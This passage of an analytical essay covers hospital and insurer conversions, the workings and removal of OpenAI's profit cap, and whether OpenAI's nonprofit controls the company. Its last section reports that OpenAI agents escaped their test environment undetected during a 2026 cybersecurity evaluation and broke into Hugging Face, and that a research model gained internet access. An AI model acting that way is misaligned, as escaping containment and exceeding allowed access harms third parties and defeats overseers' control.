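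Recent American research has concentrated on hospitals bought by private equity firms, which usually aim to resell a business within a few years. Harvard Medical School describes a 2025 study that found seven more deaths per 10,000 emergency visits by Medicare patients after such a purchase, an increase of 13%. The hospitals had cut emergency department salary spending by 18% relative to other hospitals. The evidence on lung disease is weaker. AMJ's *Private Equity Hospitals and Pulmonary Outcomes* reports that more pneumonia patients died in the hospital after a purchase, but that deaths within 30 days did not change significantly. The 30-day figure is more reliable because a hospital can change where patients die by sending them home earlier or later.

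Private equity firms often buy hospitals that are already for-profit. Harm after those purchases cannot come from lifting a nondistribution constraint, but it suggests that owners who want quick profits may behave worse than other owners.

### Nonprofits that already behaved like their rivals

Converting a nonprofit to a for-profit should change little if it already behaved like one. Duggan's earlier study, *Hospital Ownership and Public Medical Spending* (2000), tested for this using a new subsidy that California paid to hospitals that treated many poor patients. Nonprofit hospitals pursued the money as eagerly as for-profit ones. Both took profitable Medicaid patients from government hospitals, which barely responded to the subsidy because the local governments that owned them would have taken the extra revenue. Duggan concluded that the people running nonprofit hospitals were no more altruistic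 than those running for-profit ones, and found no sign that the subsidy had improved poor patients' health.

In a follow-up, *Hospital Market Structure and the Behavior of Not-for-Profit Hospitals* (2002), Duggan found that nonprofits with many for-profit hospitals nearby responded more strongly to the subsidy than those with few. This suggests that nonprofits become more like for-profits when they compete with them. It may also explain why Hadley and colleagues found so little change, since they excluded states where hospitals had rarely converted, and the remaining states had a larger for-profit sector than average. A Florida study they cite found that hospitals that later converted were already providing little unpaid care.

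CareFirst's chief executive, William Jews, made a similar argument about insurance in testimony that Beaulieu quotes. Blue Cross plans had originally charged everyone in a community the same premium, but Jews said that competition for healthy customers had forced most of them to stop long before any converted. Suppose healthy people cost $200 a month to insure and sick people cost $600. With equal numbers of each, a plan can charge everyone $400. But if a commercial insurer offers healthy people a policy for $250, they leave, and the Blue Cross plan has to charge the remaining sick people $600.

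Jews was asking permission to convert at the time, and Lieber's results suggest that he exaggerated. If Blue Cross plans had already become ordinary insurers, they would not have shifted toward healthier customers after converting. But Jews's argument explains why a nonprofit in a competitive market may be unable to do much for unprofitable customers, even if its managers want to.

Beaulieu argues that a conversion changes an insurer's conduct only if the market and regulators allow the change and it would raise the insurer's profits. Most of the evidence fits this rule. Among Blue Cross plans, only the dominant ones could raise premiums. Insurers could favor healthy customers only where the law let them charge sick people more. Because Medicare's prices are fixed, converted hospitals could not profit by charging Medicare patients more, although they could still have skimped on care.

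Beaulieu's rule should also require that the nonprofit was passing up the profit before it converted. The dominant Blue Cross plans apparently were doing so, but the California hospitals Duggan studied were not.

### What carries over to AI developers

The insurance results suggest that a limit on an AI developer's profit would affect its prices mainly where customers have few alternatives. Chatbot subscribers can easily switch, like people buying insurance in a market with many insurers. A company that has spent two years building its software around one developer's model would find it harder to switch, and might well pay more if that developer stopped limiting its profit.

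People worried about advanced AI, however, care more about safety than about prices. The closest equivalent to safety work in health care is probably treating Medicaid patients, which costs money and brings in relatively little revenue. Private operators admitted fewer of these patients when they took over government hospitals, and an AI developer under pressure for profit might similarly spend less on testing that its customers never see. But a developer facing strong competition might cut that spending even with the limit in place, just as competition led Blue Cross plans to give up equal premiums. A limit would help most if the developer had money to spare and managers who wanted to spend it on safety.

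The comparison between hospitals and AI developers is loose, since a dangerous failure could drive away a developer's customers, while a hospital that quietly admits fewer Medicaid patients usually becomes more profitable. Researchers can also count Medicaid admissions before and after a conversion, but they have no equally good measure of how careful an AI developer is.

AI developers also tend to remove limits for different reasons than hospitals do. Many of the hospitals that converted were financially weak and looking for a rescuer, whereas an AI developer is more likely to convert because it is growing quickly and wants far more capital. Its conduct may then change because it has become much larger, whatever its legal form, and there are too few similar developers to make a good comparison group for separating the two effects.

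Removing a profit cap is also a smaller change than converting a nonprofit. A nonprofit Blue Cross plan had no shareholders, so conversion created owners with a reason to want higher premiums. Investors whose returns are still well below the cap gain little new reason to push for higher prices or lower safety spending when it is removed, so even a perfect before-and-after study might find no change.

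## OpenAI's profit cap: how it worked and what replaced it

While OpenAI capped its investors' returns, it published the multiple for its first round and little else, so outsiders could not tell how close anyone was to the cap. Many of the missing figures came out in 2026, at the trial of a lawsuit by Elon Musk, an early donor, who accused OpenAI of betraying its charitable purpose. The jury ruled against him, Fortune (2026) reported. The figures show roughly how much the cap might have cost investors, and how much the nonprofit may have given up by agreeing to remove it.

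### Why a charity created a capped company

OpenAI created the capped company because donations could not cover its growing costs, which its lawyers later described in *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), a letter to California's attorney general. Progress turned out to depend on computing power, and the language model GPT-3, released in 2020, needed more than 17,000 times as much as GPT-1 had two years earlier. The board also had to pay engineers enough to keep them from joining richer companies.

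The nonprofit had two claims on the capped company it set up in 2019. First, it held a capped stake, like an investor's, which it received in exchange for some of its assets at a price based on an independent valuation. Second, it owned the residual, meaning everything left after all the capped holders had received their maximum.

Investors agreed that the company might never make a profit, and that it could put all its cash back into research without owing them anything. The cap limited what they could receive, but OpenAI did not have to pay them by any particular date.

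### What each holder could receive

OpenAI negotiated a separate cap with each investor and expected the multiples to fall as it made progress and the risk declined. The table lists the caps that are now public or easy to work out.

| Holder | Put in | Multiple | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khosla Ventures, first round | $50 million | 100 | $5 billion |
| University of Michigan, first round | $20 million | 100 | $2 billion |
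| OpenAI's nonprofit | Assets valued at $60.8 million | 100 | $6.08 billion |
| Microsoft, 2019 | $1 billion | 20 | $20 billion |
| Microsoft, 2021 | $2 billion | 6 | $12 billion |
| Microsoft, 2023 | $10 billion | 6 | $60 billion |

Fortune (2026) reported the size of Khosla's investment, and The Next Web reported Michigan's. The Next Web also described the university's stake as "now worth" $2 billion, but that figure is the ceiling, 100 times what Michigan invested, and does not show what the stake would sell for.

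Microsoft's multiples come from a filing by Musk's lawyers, quoted in Heath's *'Sideshow' concerns and billionaire dreams* (2026). The lawyers were not neutral, but their numbers add up to $92 billion, the same total that Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026) reports from Microsoft's own planning documents.

The public knew none of this in 2019. OpenAI declined to disclose Microsoft's ceiling when Fortune (2019) asked, and according to the filing, Microsoft had requested that it be kept secret. Microsoft's chief financial officer wrote in an internal email that the cap was larger than 90% of public companies, and neither "terribly constraining nor terribly altruistic." Hansmann described a similar case, in which the ceiling is so high that the capped security is in effect ordinary stock.

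Staff held profit participation units, which entitled them to a share of profits up to a limit. According to National Law Review, OpenAI never published the limits or the size of individual grants. In November 2023, when Microsoft was considering hiring most of OpenAI's staff, an OpenAI executive estimated that paying them for their units would cost about $29 billion, including $4 billion for the chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever.

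Estimates of the combined profit caps are fairly close. David Schizer, a law professor who testified for Musk, put the total under the 2023 agreement at $275 billion (Luciano-Adams, 2026, *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI*). Musk's lawyers gave $261 billion for outside investors alone. These totals probably exclude people who invested after 2023.

### The order of payment

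OpenAI's capped holders were to be paid in a set order. Michigan and other early investors ranked ahead of Microsoft, according to a court exhibit reported in Particle.news' *Court Filing Shows Michigan's Early $20 Million OpenAI Bet Targeted $2 Billion* (2026). Sacra's *OpenAI capped-profit compensation model* also places early staff ahead of Microsoft. The nonprofit came last and was entitled to whatever remained.

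For example, suppose early holders could receive up to $10 billion in total and later ones up to $90 billion. If OpenAI paid out $8 billion, all of it would go to the early holders. If it paid out $60 billion, the early holders would get their full $10 billion and the later ones $50 billion. The residual would be worth nothing until payouts passed $100 billion.

Musk's lawyers said that Microsoft would receive 49% of profits and the nonprofit 2% until outside investors had received their $261 billion. Those percentages cannot have applied throughout, since 49% of $261 billion is $128 billion, well over Microsoft's $92 billion cap. They presumably applied to one stage of the payouts.

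Schizer thought the nonprofit had done badly. Its capped stake came to about 2.2% of the $275 billion, while Microsoft's was 15 times larger. This comparison leaves out the residual, which was the nonprofit's main claim, but Schizer argued that the caps that had to be paid out before it were going to grow.

### A ceiling that grew by 20% a year

The Information and The Economist reported in 2023 that the caps would rise by 20% a year from 2025. OpenAI had not acknowledged the change, according to *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*, a forum post that collected the public evidence. The trial confirmed the increase for Microsoft. A January 2023 memo to Microsoft's board described a target of $92 billion that would rise with inflation and by a further 20% a year from 2025 until OpenAI had paid it. Schizer's testimony suggests that other investors had similar terms, though the evidence for those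 terms is weaker.

A ceiling that grows 20% a year is 1.2ⁿ times its original size after n years, so it doubles in less than four years. The table leaves out inflation and assumes that OpenAI pays investors nothing in the meantime.

| | At the start | After 10 years | After 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple on Microsoft's 2023 investment | 6 | 37 | 230 |
| Microsoft's total ceiling | $92 billion | $570 billion | $3.5 trillion |
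| All ceilings, if all grew | $275 billion | $1.7 trillion | $10.5 trillion |

A cap that grows 20% a year resembles a debt with 20% interest more than a limit. An investor who had not already reached the cap and earned less than 20% a year from 2025 onward would never reach it. OpenAI's freedom to reinvest its cash hurt the charity further, because every year without a payout added 20% to the amount that others would receive first.

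Investors could fairly argue that the cap should grow somewhat to compensate them for waiting. If OpenAI had kept a fixed ceiling of $92 billion and paid nothing for 20 years, Microsoft's maximum return would have been worth far less than it seemed in 2023. But 20% is a high rate of compensation for waiting, especially on top of a multiple that already paid investors for the risk.

### How OpenAI removed the cap

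Sam Altman, the chief executive, told staff in September 2024 that OpenAI would become a more traditional for-profit company the next year. OpenAI publicly confirmed the plan that December, and Fortune (2024) observed then that OpenAI's unusual structure was making it harder to raise money. Under the plan, the capped company would become a public benefit corporation, and the nonprofit would lose control of it.

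Nonprofits, labor leaders and former employees objected, mostly because the nonprofit would lose control. On May 5, 2025, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in charge after all and confirmed that it would remove the profit cap. OpenAI said that a capped structure had made sense when one company might dominate artificial general intelligence (AGI), but not "in a world of many great AGI companies", and that everyone would now have stock.

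Not For Private Gain (2025), a letter to the attorneys general of California and Delaware from critics including a former OpenAI employee, had until then listed the end of the caps as a rumor. The critics now listed it as definite, but focused their letter on whether directors would still have a legal duty to put the mission first. Most of OpenAI's opponents were asking for concessions on control.

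Microsoft took longer to agree. In September 2025, after what Bloomberg's *OpenAI Realignment to Give Nonprofit Over $100 Billion Stake* (2025) called "painful negotiations" with Microsoft, OpenAI promised the nonprofit at least $100 billion in stock. The recapitalization closed on October 28, after nearly a year of talks with the two attorneys general.

### What replaced it

Every holder of a capped claim exchanged it for ordinary stock, and the OpenAI Foundation did the same with its residual claim. At closing, the company was worth about $500 billion and was owned as follows:

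| Holder | Share | Approximate value |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | 26% | $130 billion |
| Microsoft | 27% | $135 billion |
| Current and former staff, and other investors | 47% | $235 billion |

Staff may have held more than half of that last group's stock. Aigazine, which is not a strong source, puts staff's stake at 26% of the company, compared with 19% for 2024 and 2025 investors and only 1% for the earliest backers. Since January 2026, OpenAI has granted new awards as ordinary stock units.

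The Foundation holds a warrant to buy more shares at a set price after 15 years if the share price has risen tenfold. The further the share price is above the set price at that point, the more shares it receives.

OpenAI's description of the warrant does not give the number of shares it covers, so outsiders cannot calculate its value from the published terms. Suppose, for example, that it covers shares equal to 10% of the company and the set price is ten times the closing price. If the price rises twentyfold, each share is worth twice the set price, so the Foundation gains half the value of those shares, or another 5% of the company. If the price rises only ninefold, the Foundation gets nothing from the warrant.

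The Foundation's tax filing for 2025 may give a better idea of the warrant's value. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026), quoting the New York Times, reports that the Foundation ended the year with $140.2 billion in equity and rights to about $26.8 billion in OpenAI shares. If those rights are the warrant, it made up about a sixth of the $167 billion total.

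### The exchange in numbers

Let C be the sum of all the ceilings and V the total that OpenAI eventually pays to everyone with a claim on its profits. Under the cap, the nonprofit's residual was max(V − C, 0). It now gets about 0.26V. The two are equal when

- V − C = 0.26V, so V = C/0.74.

The nonprofit does better with stock below that point and would have done better with the cap above it. If C is $1 trillion, roughly what $275 billion would reach after seven years of 20% growth, the two deals are equal at V = $1.35 trillion.

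| Total payouts (V) | Nonprofit under the cap | Foundation with 26% | Better for the charity |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.8 trillion | $0 | $208 billion | Stock, by $208 billion |
| $1.35 trillion | $351 billion | $351 billion | Equal |
| $5 trillion | $4 trillion | $1.3 trillion | Cap, by $2.7 trillion |

So the Foundation gave up most of the money in very good outcomes in return for a good deal more in moderate ones. Whether that was a fair trade depends on how likely the very good outcomes were, which a forecast of the average payout doesn't show. If OpenAI were certain to pay out $590 billion, the old claim would be worth nothing and the stock $153 billion. If it instead had a 90% chance of paying out $100 billion and a 10% chance of paying out $5 trillion, the average payout and the average value of the stock would be the same, but the old claim would be worth $400 billion on average.

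The formula leaves out several things, including the warrant, which would add to the Foundation's side if the share price rose enough. That would take a tenfold rise, from a valuation of $500 billion to $5 trillion. With C at $1 trillion, the warrant would therefore pay nothing in the range where the old claim becomes worth more than the stock.

Selling new shares also reduces existing shareholders' percentages. OpenAI stated that Microsoft would have held 32.5% rather than 27% without recent funding rounds. The Foundation's percentage seems to be shrinking too. In May 2026 OpenAI's valuation was $852 billion, and its representatives testified that the Foundation's stake was approaching $200 billion, or less than 24% of the company. A smaller percentage is not necessarily a loss, because new investors' money may make the whole company more valuable.

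Stock probably has the advantage in timing, because the Foundation can sell shares once there is a market for them, whereas the residual might have paid nothing for decades. The formula also omits the nonprofit's small capped stake. Even if the residual was worthless, that stake would have paid the nonprofit up to $6.08 billion, before any growth.

Finally, V does not include everything that Microsoft receives. Microsoft also gets a share of OpenAI's revenue, which the two companies have reportedly agreed to limit to $38 billion in total (Reuters, *OpenAI, Microsoft Agree to Cap Revenue-Sharing at $38 Billion*). In the October deal, OpenAI contracted to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud computing (Fortune, 2025). There is no sign that Microsoft overcharges for computing, but a cap on its investment returns would not have limited either kind of payment.

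### OpenAI's case for the exchange

OpenAI mainly argued that it could not raise enough money with a cap. Its lawyers told California's attorney general that many potential investors had declined to join recent funding rounds because of the company's structure, and that those who did invest had required it to change the structure soon. Meanwhile, Meta planned to spend up to $65 billion on AI in 2025, and Google planned to spend $75 billion. If OpenAI fell behind, the nonprofit's right to profits above the cap would be worth very little.

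The argument from competition is less straightforward. If many companies will share the profits from AI, OpenAI is less likely to exceed its caps, so the charity loses little by giving up profits above them. But then investors would gain little from removing the caps, and it is hard to see why they would refuse to invest over them. Perhaps they minded the complexity more than the limit. OpenAI's lawyers complained that the company could not offer "traditional and easy-to-understand" equity. Otherwise, the investors must have thought that profits above the caps were a real possibility, which means the charity was giving up something of value.

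Bret Taylor, who chairs the board, emphasized in *Built to benefit everyone* (2025) that the nonprofit now had a path to major resources "before AGI arrives". It has committed $25 billion to curing diseases and making society more resilient to AI's risks. This early access to resources is the strongest part of OpenAI's case. The nonprofit had shrunk after the capped company took over the research, with expenses falling from $51 million in 2018 to $3.3 million in 2019, according to Fortune (2026). At the start of 2025 it had about $14 million on hand. A charity that believes the next few years are decisive might sensibly prefer $130 billion in stock to a much larger sum that might never arrive.

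The nonprofit has given money away slowly so far, making about $41 million in grants in 2025. That total is not a fair measure of the foundation, which had received its stock only two months before the year ended, but the advantage of having resources early depends on how soon it spends them.

### What critics think the charity gave up

Critics of the exchange focus on the very large returns that the cap was meant to limit. Under the cap, almost all the money would have gone to the nonprofit if OpenAI had become as valuable as it forecast in 2019. Not For Private Gain warned in its letter that dropping the caps would transfer "potentially extraordinary future wealth and power" from the public to investors. Fortune (2025) reported that others made the same complaint about OpenAI's cofounders and staff. Greg Brockman, the company's president, testified that his stake was worth almost $30 billion,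 according to Bloomberg's *Musk's Lawyer Pushes OpenAI's Brockman to Give Back $29 Billion* (2026).

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*, quotes a calculation by the journalist Garrison Lovely, based on estimates by the economist Anton Korinek, in which OpenAI is eventually worth $30.9 trillion. With profit caps totaling $275 billion, the nonprofit would have received about $30.6 trillion, whereas a 26% stake would be worth $8 trillion.

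That comparison treats the ceilings as fixed. If they had grown by 20% a year for 20 years, they would have totaled $10.5 trillion, and the nonprofit's residual would have been $20.4 trillion. The critics would still be right that the charity lost most of the upside, but the 2023 agreement had already put a large part of that upside at risk. The growth clause deserves nearly as much attention as the exchange from those who think the exchange was unfair to the charity, but it drew much less protest because OpenAI had not announced it.

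The exchange looks more even at the $500 billion valuation investors were paying. If OpenAI had paid out that full amount on the day of closing, the nonprofit would have received more from its stock than under the cap only if C was above $370 billion. With Schizer's figure of $275 billion for C, the cap would have left the nonprofit with $225 billion, $95 billion more than its stock was worth. A single 20% increase would have raised C to $330 billion and cut the difference to $40 billion. Claims held by people who invested after 2023 could have eliminated the rest.

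But this calculation understates what the charity gave up. The residual's value could not fall below zero, and it gained a dollar for every dollar of payouts above the ceilings. When the company's future is very uncertain, as in the example with the 10% chance of $5 trillion, such a claim is worth more than an immediate payout suggests. The growth clause reduced this extra value each year that OpenAI delayed paying. If C started at $275 billion and OpenAI paid nothing for a decade, the old claim would have been worth more than the stock only if the company had grown from $500 billion by more than about 16.5% a year.

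The process was better than in some of the health insurance conversions. OpenAI says that independent financial advisers counseled the nonprofit's directors, who approved the terms unanimously, and two attorneys general reviewed them. But the announcements do not include the advisers' estimates of the residual's value or of the probability of outcomes above $1 trillion. Whether 26% was a fair price depends largely on those estimates.

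There was no auction either. Musk offered $97.4 billion for the nonprofit's business in February 2025. OpenAI's lawyers called the bid a competitor's pretext and argued that it was irrelevant because the nonprofit was not selling control. Eight months later, the Foundation ended up with a stake worth more than Musk had offered, and it kept the right to appoint the company's directors. But OpenAI's value had risen a great deal by then.

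### Whether the cap ever reduced a payment

The cap does not appear to have diverted any money from investors while it was in force. Any profit above the cap would have gone to OpenAI's nonprofit, which had $14 million in the bank and so had not received billions in excess returns. OpenAI could reinvest whatever it earned, so the question of who should receive a large profit never arose.

The cap may still have affected what investors received in the exchange. If OpenAI had been an ordinary company in 2019, the nonprofit could have bought stock with its $60.8 million of assets. Khosla's $50 million bought about 5%, so at the same price the nonprofit would have had about 6%, before dilution by later funding rounds. Instead it ended up with 26%. Some of the difference is probably payment for giving up control over parts of the business, and the 2019 valuation of its assets may have been too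 low. But the residual also gave the charity a claim that investors had to buy out before they could have ordinary stock. On that reading, the cap passed the payout test to some extent.

Microsoft already had more on paper than its original ceiling allowed. Its stake was worth $135 billion, and the ceiling was $92 billion. Even a 20% increase would have raised the ceiling to only about $110 billion. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, suggested at the trial that Microsoft could have expected a larger stake if OpenAI had become a regular company. The earliest backers may not have reached their ceilings. If they held only 1% of the company, their stock was worth about $5 billion at closing, less than the $7 billion that Khosla and Michigan alone could have received under the cap.

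### Why the cap did not last

The cap did not last. In 2019 Microsoft's finance chief thought it was not much of a constraint. Four years later, when OpenAI's prospects were much better, the investors' caps were due to start rising. By the time the company was worth more than most estimates of the combined caps, investors were refusing to put money in unless it changed its structure, and within about a year the cap was gone. OpenAI had left room for this in 2019, when it wrote that it might "update our implementation as the world changes". It described its commitment to the mission as permanent but did not promise that the cap would be.

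This fits both the view that a limit on profit lasts until it becomes expensive and the view that the need for capital matters more than any limit. The timing can't distinguish between them, because a cap becomes expensive to existing investors just as it starts to deter new ones.

A shortage of capital is a reason to offer new investors uncapped stock, but it does not explain why OpenAI also removed the caps for Microsoft and the first-round backers, who had agreed to them and already invested their money. OpenAI could, in principle, have kept the old caps on old investments. But it needed Microsoft's support for the new structure, and Microsoft had no reason to give that support without getting something in return. New investors might also have disliked a company in which only some holders had capped claims. So the need for new capital probably explains why OpenAI reopened the arrangement,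 and the bargaining power of existing investors helps explain why none of the old caps survived.

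## Whether the nonprofit controls OpenAI in practice

Now that OpenAI has removed its cap on investors' profits, its main safeguard is the nonprofit's control of the company. The nonprofit can still choose directors who refuse to put profit ahead of safety. Its board already controlled the company before 2025. The board used that power against the chief executive once, when it fired him in November 2023, and it reinstated him within days.

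### The dismissal and return of Sam Altman

The board dismissed Altman on November 17, 2023, saying without elaborating that he "was not consistently candid in his communications". OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, left with him. By Monday, Microsoft had announced that both men would lead a new AI research team there, Fortune (2023) reported. Nearly all of OpenAI's employees had by then threatened to leave unless the board resigned and reinstated the two men. Altman returned after five days, and most of the directors who had dismissed him soon left the board.

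The board had the legal power to dismiss Altman, but it could not make other employees stay. If they had left for Microsoft, as they threatened to, the nonprofit would have controlled a company with almost no staff, while the same people built similar systems for a company that no nonprofit controlled. Even a director who cared only about the mission might therefore reasonably have preferred to take Altman back.

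The employees had money at stake too. Investors led by Thrive Capital were about to buy stock from staff and other holders at an $86 billion valuation. Clark, Holmes and Victor reported in *OpenAI's $86 Billion Share Sale in Jeopardy Following Altman Firing* that three former employees who had planned to sell now expected the sale to fail or to bring a lower price. The sale was back on track once Altman returned, and The Information put its size at up to $1 billion or possibly more. Divided equally among about 770 employees, $1 billion would have been $1.3 million each, though former staff and investors could also sell.

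Microsoft's offer made the staff's threat to leave credible. If Microsoft had been willing to pay the $29 billion that an OpenAI executive thought the staff's profit units were worth, they could have moved without losing much. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, testified in 2026 that he had feared a mass departure. He wanted to hire Altman and Brockman partly to stop them from starting a rival or joining Google or Musk's company, Courthouse News reported. Microsoft therefore had good reason to make the offer whether or not the board was right about Altman.

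*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, an article in the Harvard Law Review, uses this episode to revise a theory by the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales that shareholders cause companies to abandon their social purposes. In their account, a bidder who plans to abandon a costly purpose can offer a high price for the shares. Each small shareholder knows that one sale will not decide the outcome, so even those who care about the purpose may sell. Directors who expect such a bid abandon the purpose first to keep the bidder away.

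OpenAI had blocked that route by giving its investors no control over the board. But it had also given large claims on future profits to its staff and its main supplier of computing, and it could not operate without either. The article calls such groups "superstakeholders" and predicts that they will push AI companies toward profit even where shareholders cannot.

The theory fits the events of 2023 well, but the board handled the dismissal badly. Nadella called it "amateur city" and said he could not get clear answers from the directors. The directors seem to have had a stronger case than they made at the time. Ilya Sutskever, one of the directors who removed Altman, had been considering his concerns for about a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk*. Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, testified that Altman would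 tell one person one thing and another the opposite, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026). ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* (2026) reported that Altman denied trying to deceive the board and blamed "misunderstandings".

If the board had explained itself, it might have kept enough of the staff to survive. The episode is therefore weaker evidence about how a well-prepared board with a specific safety complaint would fare than about how a board that surprised everybody would.

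Employees now have much more to lose, however. If they own about a quarter of the company, their stock was worth around $200 billion at the May 2026 valuation, more than twice the whole company's value when they signed the letter. Sutskever, for example, turned down $6 million a year at Google to join OpenAI. He has since left, but ABC7 News reported that he now puts his stake at about $7 billion.

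### What California and Delaware required

The recapitalization gave the nonprofit's powers a firmer basis. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) records what OpenAI promised in return for the state's agreement not to object. OpenAI is incorporated in Delaware, whose attorney general hired an independent financial adviser for the review and obtained similar commitments before issuing a statement of no objection.

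| Subject | What the nonprofit gets | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| The company's directors | Sole power to appoint them, and power to remove them | Lasts only while the nonprofit keeps its special "Class N" stock |
| Safety and security | The company's directors may consider only the mission, and not shareholders' returns | The memorandum does not define these issues |
| Releases | Its Safety and Security Committee can require precautions or halt a release, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it | The committee has to learn of the danger in time |
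| Separate directors | The committee's chair and one other director stay off the company's board | Everyone else may sit on both |
| Major changes | Its approval is necessary to change the mission or sell the company | It may give that approval |
| Help from the company | Free use of the research, models and staff that it reasonably needs | The staff still work for the company |

The safety rule is the strongest of these terms. Directors of a public benefit corporation normally balance shareholders' interests against other things, but on safety questions OpenAI's directors must not consider shareholders' interests at all. The Foundation is also a shareholder, so on a literal reading the rule bars directors from allowing a dangerous release on the grounds that the Foundation could spend its gains on medical research.

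The nonprofit's control in practice depends largely on which questions count as safety questions. Suppose OpenAI wants to release a model in March to match a rival, and its testers ask to wait until June. Whether to wait is plainly a safety decision. But the testers may need the extra three months because the company hired too few of them a year earlier. Staffing looks more like a business decision, in which directors may consider returns, yet it affects how much the safety committee knows when it reviews a release.

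The nonprofit's board can also end the nonprofit's control by giving up the Class N stock. California must get 21 days' notice before the nonprofit agrees to a change of control or of the company's mission. That gives the state time to respond, but the memorandum does not require its consent.

The nonprofit's board was prepared to give up control under OpenAI's first restructuring plan. OpenAI changed that plan after "engagement and prompting" by the two attorneys general, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). The nonprofit still controls the company largely because state officials insisted on it.

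### Two boards with nearly the same members

The Foundation's board appoints the company's board, but the two boards have mostly the same members. When the recapitalization closed, seven of the Foundation's eight directors also sat on the company's board. The exception was Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee and attends the company board's meetings without a vote. In July 2026, two finance executives, David Vélez and Robin Vince, joined both boards.

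Paul Christiano became the second separate director in September, seven weeks before the deadline. He led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and later founded the nonprofit Alignment Research Center. The OpenAI Foundation also put him on the safety committee and made him a nonvoting observer at the company. He still advises the US government's center for AI standards, where he will recuse himself from all matters involving OpenAI and from all model evaluations.

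Christiano was a risky choice from management's point of view. According to Jordan News' *OpenAI Appoints AI Safety Researcher Paul Christiano to Its Board* (2026), he had warned of a real risk that people would permanently lose control of AI, and thought the industry, including OpenAI, was not on course to reduce that risk to an acceptable level. His appointment is some evidence that the Foundation wants to hear criticism.

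The *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), published by critics of the restructuring a year after the agreements, concludes that OpenAI met the minimum requirements for nonprofit control "but not the intent". Nine of the Foundation's eleven directors, all except Kolter and Christiano, still sit on both boards. If the Foundation decides by simple majority, Kolter and Christiano would need four of those nine to join them to remove anyone from the company's board. Those four would probably have helped to make the decisions they were being asked to overrule.

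OpenAI may also have done less than it first promised. California's memorandum required that, within a year, a "current" director besides Kolter serve only on the nonprofit's board, and OpenAI wrote that a second director would "transition" to that role. Both words suggest that an existing director would leave the company's board, but the Foundation instead appointed a new director, Christiano. Delaware's version required only two separate directors, which OpenAI now has, and the critics accept that Christiano's appointment satisfied California's too. But if an existing director had also left the company's board, three of the eleven directors would now serve only the nonprofit.

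OpenAI defends the overlap as a way to avoid "fragmented governance". This has some merit because a director who attends and votes at the company's meetings learns about its plans early, while a fully separate board may hear only what managers choose to pass on. But Kolter gets the same information as an observer, so the other directors could presumably stay informed without serving on both boards. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* cites research on foundation-owned companies in which some separation between the foundation's directors and the company's managers helped keep the profit motive from dominating.

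Some directors have other business interests. The report card lists a $20 billion contract with Cerebras, a chipmaker in which Altman, Brockman and a director, Adam D'Angelo, hold stock. OpenAI signed the contract about two months after the agreement with California. Altman's stakes in companies that deal with OpenAI total more than $2 billion. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, runs Sierra, an AI company and OpenAI business partner. OpenAI nonetheless classes Taylor and D'Angelo as independent directors, and under the memorandum the company's own board judges whether a director's outside interests matter.

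These deals raise the same concern as the nursing homes' payments to related parties, but an insider who owns only a small part of the supplier gains much less from an inflated price. If OpenAI overpaid Cerebras by 5%, or $1 billion, a person with 1% of Cerebras would gain roughly $10 million. The overlap does not show that OpenAI overpaid, but some of the people best placed to check the price would benefit from a high one.

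### The Foundation's money and staff

The Foundation gave away $41 million in 2025, about 0.025% of the $167 billion in equity and share rights it held at the end of the year. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) puts the number of recipients at more than 200. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI's Foundation to Donate $40.5 Million to US Nonprofits* (2025) reports that the grants paid for services such as job training for young people and mental health support for veterans.

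Giving has since grown quickly. In March 2026, Taylor wrote in *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* that the Foundation expected to invest at least $1 billion over the next year. TMTPost's *OpenAI非营利基金会资产达1670亿美元，成为美国资产规模最大的慈善机构* (2026) reports that by early December it had approved $1 billion in commitments over eight months and paid out several hundred million dollars. The Foundation thus seems to have reached its target early, at least in commitments.

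That is still only 0.6% of its assets. American law generally requires a private foundation, the usual form for a charity funded by an endowment, to pay out about 5% of its investments each year. For an endowment of $167 billion, that would be more than $8 billion. The OpenAI Foundation avoids this requirement because it still qualifies as a public charity. Aprill explains why in *Is OpenAI Foundation a Private Foundation?* Public charity status also matters for control, because a private foundation and its insiders usually may not own more than 20% of a company's voting stock. A 5% payout would be hard at present because nearly all of the Foundation's wealth is stock in a company that is not yet publicly traded.

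To check the company, the Foundation needs its own staff as well as money, and it has only begun to hire them. In August 2026 the OpenAI Foundation described its team as "still small" and advertised more than 20 positions, mostly for running grant programs. Three of the five senior people whom Taylor named in March had worked at OpenAI. One of them, the OpenAI cofounder Wojciech Zaremba, leads the program that will pay for independent testing of AI models. That testing might embarrass OpenAI, though he may also understand better than anyone else what the testers should look for.

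The safety committee has a similar problem. The report card repeats a warning from Not For Private Gain that a handful of part-time directors can do little. It also treats proper staffing of the committee as a requirement of the memorandum, but the memorandum contains no such term. The memorandum gives the committee authority and separately lets the Foundation ask to use the company's employees. A committee that relies on the company's staff will find it hard to learn what the company's managers don't want it to know.

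### Pauses, departures and dismissals

OpenAI came under closer scrutiny after July 2026, when its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. According to the report card, the agents escaped their test environment undetected. The committee's power to halt releases would not have prevented the break-in, because it happened before any release. The committee also oversees model development, but it could hardly have stopped the escape when nobody had noticed it.

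On August 18, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* (2026). It also stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited access to the internet.

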